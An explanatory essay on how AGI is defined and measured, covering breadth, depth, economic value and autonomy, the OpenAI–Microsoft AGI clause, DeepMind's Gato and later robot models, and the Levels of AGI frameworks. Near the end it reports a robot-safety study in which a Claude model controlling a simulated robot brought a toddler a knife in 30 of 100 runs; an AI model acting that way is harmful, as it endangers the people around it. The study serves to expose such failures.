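# Breadth, Depth, Economic Value and Autonomy in Working Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

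## What an operational definition of general AI has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability or better. There is no agreed test for it. Laboratories, contract lawyers and legislators all use some version of the idea, but they measure different things: how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, what its work is worth, or how far it acts without people. The same system can therefore count as general AI under one document but not another. This becomes a practical problem when a payment between two companies, or a duty to test a model before release, depends on whether the system qualifies.

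When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. It was unclear which definition he meant. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) uses the wording of OpenAI's 2018 Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that was generally smarter than humans but had no autonomy would meet the first definition and fail the second.

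The claim had no consequences. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack. OpenAI also found that the same model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, and this finding did affect the release. Fried reports that the company slowed the release to add safety tests and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

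### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, contains the first known definition of AGI. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production would make arms races unstable. The paper defines AGI as AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This definition combines a comparison with the brain, a requirement of breadth and a requirement of usefulness. Usefulness mattered most to the argument, and Gubrud's examples were running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious.

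Computer scientists coined the term independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI," which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years afterward. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, date this to 2001. They define the term as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This version drops Gubrud's industrial and military uses and relies mainly on comparison with humans. They point out that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

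Goertzel also had a reservation about the word "general." He writes that every real system is better at some problems than at others, so no real intelligence will ever be totally general. If that is right, generality comes in degrees, and anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

### Models, weights, agents and training compute

Deciding which AI models count as general requires knowing what a model is. A modern AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a caption. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, often many billions of them, and they determine how it responds. The developer sets the weights by training the model, using a program that repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce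 the error.

An agent is a system that acts in an environment, and today it is usually a model inside a loop. Software gives the model a description of the situation, and the model produces an action, such as a click, a typed command or a motor signal. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. The choice of software can greatly affect an agent's score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organizer's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Whoever writes a test of "the system" therefore has to specify whether that means the model alone or the model with its surrounding software.

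An operational definition also has to specify which model is being assessed. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. AGI Society rightly objects to crediting one model with the combined work of several.

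Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, but the total in FLOP also depends on how fast the chips are, how long they ran and how much of that time they were busy. Developers can calculate compute before testing a model, which helps explain its place in the EU AI Act, but two models with equal compute can differ widely in what they can do.

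### Four properties that vary independently

Task breadth is the range of tasks a system can do at a stated standard. An assistant that can draft a lease, fix a computer program and plan a week of meals has more breadth than a spam filter. The standard is essential because a chatbot will attempt almost anything, and the number of tasks it does well enough to count falls as the required quality rises.

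Modality breadth is the number of kinds of input and output a system handles, such as text, images, sound or motor commands, regardless of how well it handles each. A phone app that reads street signs aloud takes in images and produces sound, but it does only one job.

Depth is how well a system does a given task, compared with skilled people or with the best specialist system. Morris and colleagues express it as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the machine only with literate adults who are fluent in English. On their scale, IBM's 1990s chess computer Deep Blue reaches at least the 99th percentile, and the chess program Stockfish outperforms every human.

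Autonomy is how far a system pursues a task without human direction or approval. A coding agent that works overnight and submits a finished repair has more autonomy than the same model offering a programmer one line at a time. Because the same model can be used in both ways, Morris and colleagues treat autonomy largely as a choice about deployment. They argue that greater ability makes more autonomy workable, but designers and users still decide how much to allow. In their example, a driving instructor will want the learner to steer even when the car can drive itself anywhere.

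Some familiar kinds of system have very different profiles:

| System | Task breadth | Modality breadth | Depth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Chess positions in, moves out | Above every human | Low as an analysis tool, high when it plays unattended |
| Weak captioning chatbot | Captions and small talk | Images and text | Poor | Low: it responds only to requests |
| Strong text-only assistant | Very wide | Text | Professional standard on many tasks | The user's choice |
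| Thermostat | One task | Temperature in, a switch out | Adequate | High: it runs for months unattended |

The four properties influence one another. Morris and colleagues expect high autonomy to work well only in systems that also know when to ask a human for help, which is itself a skill. But none of the properties can substitute for another, and some disputes about AGI are about which one counts. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so much, in several languages and modalities. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably has breadth without enough performance. Gato, DeepMind's 2022 network that played games, captioned images, chatted and moved a robot arm, raises the same disagreement more clearly because it was very broad and mostly shallow.

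Economic value does not belong in the table as a fifth property because it measures results. A system's earnings depend on its abilities and autonomy, but also on its price, its competitors, its customers and the law. If a regulator barred a diagnostic model from hospitals, its earnings would collapse even though the model had not changed. Morris and colleagues note that definitions based on value tend to require deployment, since a system must be in use to earn anything, yet a capable system may go unused for legal, ethical or social reasons. They add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. Earnings can also overstate a system's generality, since a program that only chooses advertisements can earn a lot of money.

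### Test, threshold, judge and consequence

An operational definition is one with a test, a threshold and someone entitled to decide whether the threshold is met. If that decision creates an obligation or changes someone's rights, the definition also serves as a trigger.

The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, show what happens when some of these parts are weak. For years, their contract provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The public definition of AGI was the Charter's, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that a contract of this kind needs something more concrete. The companies apparently agreed, since Willison relates a report by the news site The Information that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems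 able to generate about $100 billion in total profits. This threshold still left room for argument, because the companies could disagree about whether a system was able to generate profits it had not yet made.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed who would decide whether AGI had been achieved. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced new terms under which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though those rights would lapse after 2030 in any case. An outside panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could credibly decide alone. The announcement did not specify a test or threshold for the panel to apply.

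The same agreement also had a different kind of limit, based on a quantity that engineers can count. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

The AGI clause lasted six more months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison reads this as the end of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his statement did not affect payments between the two companies.

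OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is far more complete. It concerns one ability and, as Fried describes it, is met when a model has the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Meeting the threshold leads to restrictions on release. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has met it, which is an obvious weakness.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

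A trigger for safety obligations can be over-inclusive, catching systems that pose little danger, or under-inclusive, missing systems that pose a lot. Adjusting its threshold helps only if the property it measures is related to the danger. For example, a law requiring safety tests for every model with two or more modalities would cover a weak captioning chatbot but miss a text-only model that could break into a hospital's network. Raising the threshold to four modalities would exempt the chatbot but still miss the text-only model.

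A rule based on depth alone, covering any system with superhuman skill at any task, would include the chess engine Stockfish. Requiring breadth instead, such as skill at most human tasks, would exclude a system with expert knowledge of chemistry and few other skills. Morris and colleagues warn that strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that acquired it before strong ethical reasoning.

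A trigger also has to apply early enough, because the system isn't covered until it does. A test of actual profits cannot apply before a product is on sale. Legal powers can have the same gap. Constantin notes that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market. The American review that Astra went through before release was voluntary.

How precise a definition must be depends on its use, and researchers can tolerate a lot of imprecision. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, decline to fix the share of tasks a system must pass, and would have developers publish a model's mixture of performance levels. This is sensible for tracking progress but would make a poor contract, because the parties need to know on a particular day whether the money is due. The parties can, however, agree on any measure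 they can both check, including a profit figure that scientists would not accept as a test of intelligence.

A law binds developers who never agreed to its terms, and it is supposed to protect the public. It therefore needs evidence that outsiders can verify, if possible before release, and a test that developers cannot escape by removing a modality or dividing the work among several models. Parts of the test may also need to be secret. Morris and colleagues favor including dangerous skills in an AGI benchmark, but they acknowledge that malicious actors could train models to do well on a public one.

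## Gato: one network trained on 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports both Gato's range and its weaknesses in detail, which makes Gato a good test of these definitions. Earlier researchers had often used one design for many games, but they usually trained a separate copy for each. Gato is a generalist agent, meaning one model that uses the same weights for all its tasks, across many environments and modalities.

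### How text, images and torques become one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, and it predicts the next token in a sequence. Reed and colleagues turned text, images, button presses and robot movements into tokens. They gave each of 32,000 text fragments its own number. They cut images into 16-by-16-pixel squares, arranged in reading order, and a small image-processing network converted each square into a form the transformer could use. Button presses were already whole numbers.

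Continuous quantities, such as the torque (turning force) at a robot's joint, needed another step. The researchers divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upward, so a torque of 0.5 would become token 32,768. Sensor readings can fall far outside that range, so they first compressed the readings with this formula:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

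A reading of 1 becomes about 0.45 and a reading of 256 becomes 1, so the conversion preserves finer differences between small readings than between large ones.

Each moment of a game or a robot's movement then consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens, and an episode is a series of such moments. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

L = −Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

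Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability the network assigns to it given all the tokens before it. The factor m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, so Gato learns to predict only text and actions.

The actions in Gato's training data came mostly from specialist programs that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. Reed and colleagues recorded these programs and found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the program's best sustained score. Gato learned only by imitating the recordings, so it had no direct way to discover a strategy that the specialist programs had not found.

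Two tasks can also look identical at the start. For example, the same arm facing the same blocks might have to put red on blue or blue on green. To indicate which task was meant, the researchers put part of another episode of the same task before a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, where the goal is visible. In tests, they prompted Gato with a successful demonstration. Gato then ran in the usual agent loop, producing each action token by token, and software converted the tokens back into button presses or torques.

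Gato had 1.18 billion weights, while PaLM, a language model of the same year, had 540 billion. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. The arm needed a command every twentieth of a second, and even at this size the network took about a hundredth of a second too long. Training took about four days and used roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, estimated at six operations per weight for each training token.

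### What counts as a task, and as success

Gato exceeded 50% of the expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, where 0% is the score of a program that acts at random and 100% is the score of the expert that supplied the training data. The experts are machines, so these percentages don't compare Gato with humans. On the 51 standard Atari games, Gato averaged 30.9% of the expert's score, but it matched or beat the average human on 23 games and more than doubled the human score on 11. The experts played far above human level on some games but below it on seven others, where even a perfect imitation of the expert would have scored below the average human.

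The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight text and image datasets, such as a collection of web pages and a set of captioned photographs. The datasets have no expert score, so they could not have counted among the 450. Without them, the success rate is still about three in four.

The task count depends much more on how the researchers divided the control tasks. DM Lab, a suite of first-person 3D environments, supplies 254 of the 604. Reed and colleagues explain that 237 of its levels use almost the same map and differ mainly in features such as wall color and lighting, although the designers meant them to test varied skills, including climbing stairs and using tools. The DM Control Suite, a set of about 30 physics exercises, supplies another 110 tasks because it appears in four versions. Counting families of environments instead would reduce the 596 control tasks to 11.

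| Environment | Tasks | Gato's average, as % of expert score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DM Lab (3D navigation) | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 1 | 68.0 |
| DM Control Suite, using physical measurements | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL (walking with altered bodies) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0 |
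| Atari, standard games | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, using images | 28 | 26.3 |

DM Lab is the largest group of tasks and one of the easiest for Gato. If nearly all its levels cleared the 50% mark, as the average suggests, they account for more than half of the 450 successes, and the success rate on the other control tasks is roughly 60%. A legal threshold expressed as a number of tasks would also depend on how tasks are divided, so a developer could meet or avoid it by splitting or merging them.

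The two Control Suite rows show that breadth across modalities guarantees little about depth. The tasks are largely the same, but Gato's relative score was less than half as high when it worked from images.

Reed and colleagues call Gato's dialogue and captioning rudimentary. Its replies were usually relevant but often superficial or factually wrong, even in hand-picked examples. For one photograph, the first three captions described a man biting a kite, a big truck, and a truck with a kite painted on the back. The researchers expected scaling up to improve the dialogue. The training mix may also have contributed to the weak replies, since the main text collection made up only 6.7% of it.

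Gato did better with the real robot arm. The task was to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one, using shapes that were not in the training data. In 200 attempts with each set of shapes, Gato performed about as well as a program that imitated experts on this task alone. On one set, Gato succeeded 24.5% of the time and the other program 23%. On another, the rates were 66.5% and 66%. Learning hundreds of other tasks therefore did not make Gato worse at this one, though both programs failed often.

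### Was Gato too small?

Gato compared less favorably with a specialist on Atari games. Reed and colleagues trained the same 1.18-billion-weight architecture on the 51 Atari games alone, and this specialist beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The experts had also failed to beat the average human on the remaining seven. The researchers took the gap between Gato and the specialist as a sign that a larger Gato might do better, and repeated that they had limited its size because it had to control the robot.

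Some evidence supports this explanation. In *A Generalist Agent*, average performance rose with size across versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights when the amount of training data was equal. But the Atari specialist was no larger than Gato, so size alone cannot explain why it won. It could devote all its weights and training to Atari, whereas the standard Atari games made up 9.5% of Gato's training mix. Training a larger generalist on the same mix would have helped to distinguish a shortage of weights from a shortage of Atari training, but *A Generalist Agent* reports no such experiment. It does report that a specialist with only 79 million weights succeeded 96.6% of the time across 50 Meta-World tasks, which suggests that a narrow system can perform well with very little capacity.

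O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*, a commentary on Gato, is too generous in maintaining that learning to excel at Space Invaders does not interfere with the ability to chat. Space Invaders is not among the 23 games on which Gato reached human level, and the specialist reached that level on 21 more games than Gato did, which suggests that sharing one network reduced performance.

### Learning tasks outside the training data

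A system that can do 604 tasks may still be unable to learn a new one, so Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato could. They left four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned the network on each, continuing its training on between one and a thousand demonstrations. They used the 364-million-weight version to save computing power. For comparison, they also fine-tuned versions that had earlier been trained only on tasks from the same family, only on text and images, or not at all.

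Broad training helped on two of the tasks, swinging up a pole attached to a cart and assembling parts with a simulated arm. The version trained on everything learned best, followed by the version trained on tasks from the same family. Training on text and images alone gave no benefit on the pole task and made the assembly task harder to learn than starting from nothing, which is called negative transfer. On the third task, collecting apples in the right order in DM Lab, text and images did help, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural, but training on DM Lab alone was enough for a nearly perfect score. On the fourth, Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suspect the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

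The full-size Gato also adapted to a new instruction on the real robot. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. The gain is large, but Gato had already trained on stacking red on blue, which is a similar task. In a simulated stacking experiment, the version trained only on stacking adapted best overall, so training on a wider range of tasks gave no advantage there.

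All these experiments changed the network's weights. Ideally, the network could learn a new task from a demonstration in the prompt, as people often learn by watching a colleague. In early tests on new environments, Reed and colleagues found no significant improvement from such prompts. They attributed this to the network's short context, since it could use only 1,024 tokens at once. The stacking robot's two cameras produce 128 image squares at every step, so 1,024 tokens would hold less than half a second of a demonstration.

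### The 2022 dispute over scale

Reed and colleagues did not describe Gato as AGI, but they expected that scaling up the same basic approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent. Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project, went much further on Twitter on May 14, 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web reprinted the thread in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*. Besides larger models, de Freitas called for safer and more efficient ones, better memory, more modalities and "innovative data," and said that solving these problems "is what will deliver AGI." He added that philosophy about symbols was unnecessary because large networks could already create and manipulate them.

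The thread was a reply to Tristan Greene, a writer at The Next Web, who had compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games rather than one game that can be played 600 ways. Greene called Gato a neat bundle of narrow models and argued that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. His description is wrong about the design, because Gato is a single model, and the pole and assembly experiments show that training on some tasks helped with others. But prompting failed in new environments, which supports Greene's larger point.

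Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied in his newsletter with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He acknowledged that Gato could do things across modalities that no earlier system had done, and that de Freitas was asking for more than bigger models. But he objected that Gato combined moments of brilliance with "absolute discomprehension." He argued that neural networks had made the same kinds of errors since 1988, despite enormous growth in data and computing power, and that researchers should therefore learn from how humans reason and acquire concepts. He also argued that success on some problems did not guarantee success on the rest. Marcus quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalization.

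The disagreement was about how to interpret errors that become rarer as models grow. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists had quickly disappeared in newer language models. Marcus accepted that correct answers had become more likely but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. His position is hard to test unless he specifies an error that larger models will continue to make.

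Marcus continued to reject the scaling hypothesis as the models improved. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of about half a trillion dollars. He again declared the hypothesis finished in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, published more than three and a half years after his first essays on the subject. Both articles came before the robot results of late 2026.

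### Robots after Gato

DeepMind's later robot models kept Gato's idea of turning images and words into movement, but divided the work between models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one model plans and a second, a vision-language-action model, converts the plan into low-level commands. The Gemini Robotics 2 series of July 2026 could control a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers, and adapt to a new machine within hours. It was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026).

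In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids. Its depth varied widely. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid (up from zero for the earlier model), 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping litter into a dustpan.

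Gemini Robotics 2.5 also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials, and that two models produced the result together, with one following the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. This system is far more useful than Gato but, unlike Gato, does not meet the strict definition of a generalist agent.

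General-purpose language models learned to control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

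Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test was a simulation, so it doesn't measure how well the models would perform on real hardware.

Other comparisons found similar strengths and weaknesses. In an October 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other general models beat specialist robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialist called Paimon at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (2026) describes a model that recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. Anthropic found that language models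 mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

Progress has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which general language models rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot system. The best system could reliably do 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks followed since January 2025, up from 25% three months earlier. "Reliably" here means in at least four out of five attempts. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

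These results favor de Freitas over the critics who saw Gato as a dead end. Models built for general use now outperform many systems built for robots. They also come much closer to Greene's own standard for general intelligence, because they can improve at a new task by making a few attempts and using their own notes, with no change to their weights. The results also support de Freitas's remark about symbols, since a model that writes its own control program is creating and manipulating symbols.

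Shanahan's doubt about scaling *alone* is harder to settle, because the systems of 2026 differ from Gato in training data, memory and surrounding software as well as size, and nobody has isolated the effect of size. De Freitas's list of scaling problems was so broad that almost any engineering advance would count in its favor. Marcus can also cite the pot as a failure of ordinary physical understanding, although one hint was enough to correct it and overall scores are rising quickly.

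### Safety concerns, then and now

DeepMind did not release Gato to users, and the model's documentation ruled out commercial and military use. Reed and colleagues nevertheless warned that tools for reducing the harms of generalist agents were underdeveloped. People might trust a robot too much because it seemed human, and malicious users might exploit it. A behavior could also carry over into the wrong setting, such as fighting moves from an arcade game appearing in a physical robot. The boxing experiment suggests that this last danger was remote for Gato, which transferred little between Atari and other tasks. The warning applied mainly to more capable successors.

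凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of disguised harmful requests in a robot safety test, compared with 82% for an earlier robot model. But models that behave safely in text do not reliably do so when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions. In the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. Still, a model could pass a text-only safety test and be dangerous when it controls a robot.

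## Measuring depth and breadth

Most of Gato's scores compare it with the programs that supplied its training data, so they reveal little about how close it came to human ability. Morris and colleagues proposed the Levels of AGI, a scale that compares systems with people by rating their skill and the range of tasks it covers. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead proposed a single percentage score based on the kinds of tests psychologists use to measure human intelligence. Both scales measure systems against people, but they differ in which tasks they count and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

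### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues drew on nine earlier definitions of AGI to build a grid. Its rows measure depth, which they call performance, and its columns measure breadth, which they call generality. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Their main examples are learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. These were their ratings in 2023:

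| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
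| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated these chatbots Emerging AGI.

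The grid also separates definitions that people often treat as equivalent. Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, and Morris and colleagues match this definition to Competent AGI. They match OpenAI's Charter definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. A company could truthfully announce AGI by Legg's definition long before meeting the Charter's.

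Some levels cover a much wider range of ability than others. Emerging starts at the ability of an unskilled person, while Competent starts at the median of people who have the skill. In translation from Hungarian, for example, an unskilled person knows no Hungarian and the median skilled person reads it fluently. A translation program could improve greatly between those two points and still be rated Emerging.

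Morris and colleagues place a system on the grid by its capabilities and not its internal processes, so it need not be conscious or think as people do to rate highly. This limits the test to what outsiders can observe. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) relates an objection from François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. The metacognitive requirement partly addresses this objection, because a system that has to learn an unfamiliar skill during the test cannot have practiced it beforehand.

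Morris and colleagues also did not require systems to perform physical tasks. They noted that robots lagged behind other AI and that most definitions of AGI concerned non-physical tasks. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general, but a system without it could still reach the highest level.

Their test also measures a system's potential, so a demonstration is enough even if no one has put the system to use. Potential can exceed everyday performance by a full level. They rated DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Skilled users were selling such prompts online. The higher rating is the relevant one for safety, because a determined attacker will learn to write good prompts or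 buy them.

### Which tasks, and how many

Morris and colleagues suggested areas for a benchmark to cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, but did not propose a benchmark themselves. They left open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They describe the share in some places as "most" tasks or "the majority," but in another they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%.

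That difference could decide a system's rating. A system that performs at the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and fails the other 40 would be rated Exceptional AGI if a simple majority is enough, but would fall short of Competent if it has to pass 90 tasks.

Published benchmark results rarely show which performance level a model has reached, because most give the share of tasks it completed and not its rank among people. AGI Society lists scores for GPT-6 Astra of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. To convert these scores into performance levels, testers would have to give the same tasks to skilled adults. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, compared Astra with people and found that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the test's levels. ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score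 on the test would not prove AGI.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing tests in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The group, which included Morris and Legg, divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

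In Burnell and colleagues' procedure, testers give an AI system a range of private tasks for each of ten faculties, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperformed. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no combined score.

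In "Levels of AGI," Morris and colleagues compared a system with people who had the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high school diploma in the United States). The choice matters little for a common skill like reading but a great deal for rare ones. A program with one semester's worth of Hungarian would beat nearly everyone in a representative American sample but remain far below the median translator.

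The requirement for breadth is stricter. Burnell and colleagues regard a system that lags behind people in even one faculty as lacking human generality, but they do not say what profile would count as AGI. They write that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were largely missing. Many of the better existing tests were public, so the answers could have been in models' training data. In their announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and Kelly invited the public to help build new tests through a hackathon on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions.

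Deciding what counts as part of the system is also difficult. If a model can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But a model without its usual software may be very different from the product people use. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including built-in tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model will seem more intelligent when engineers build better software around it, much as a person would with a calculator.

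A later Google DeepMind test measures consistency, an aspect of depth that average scores can hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions.

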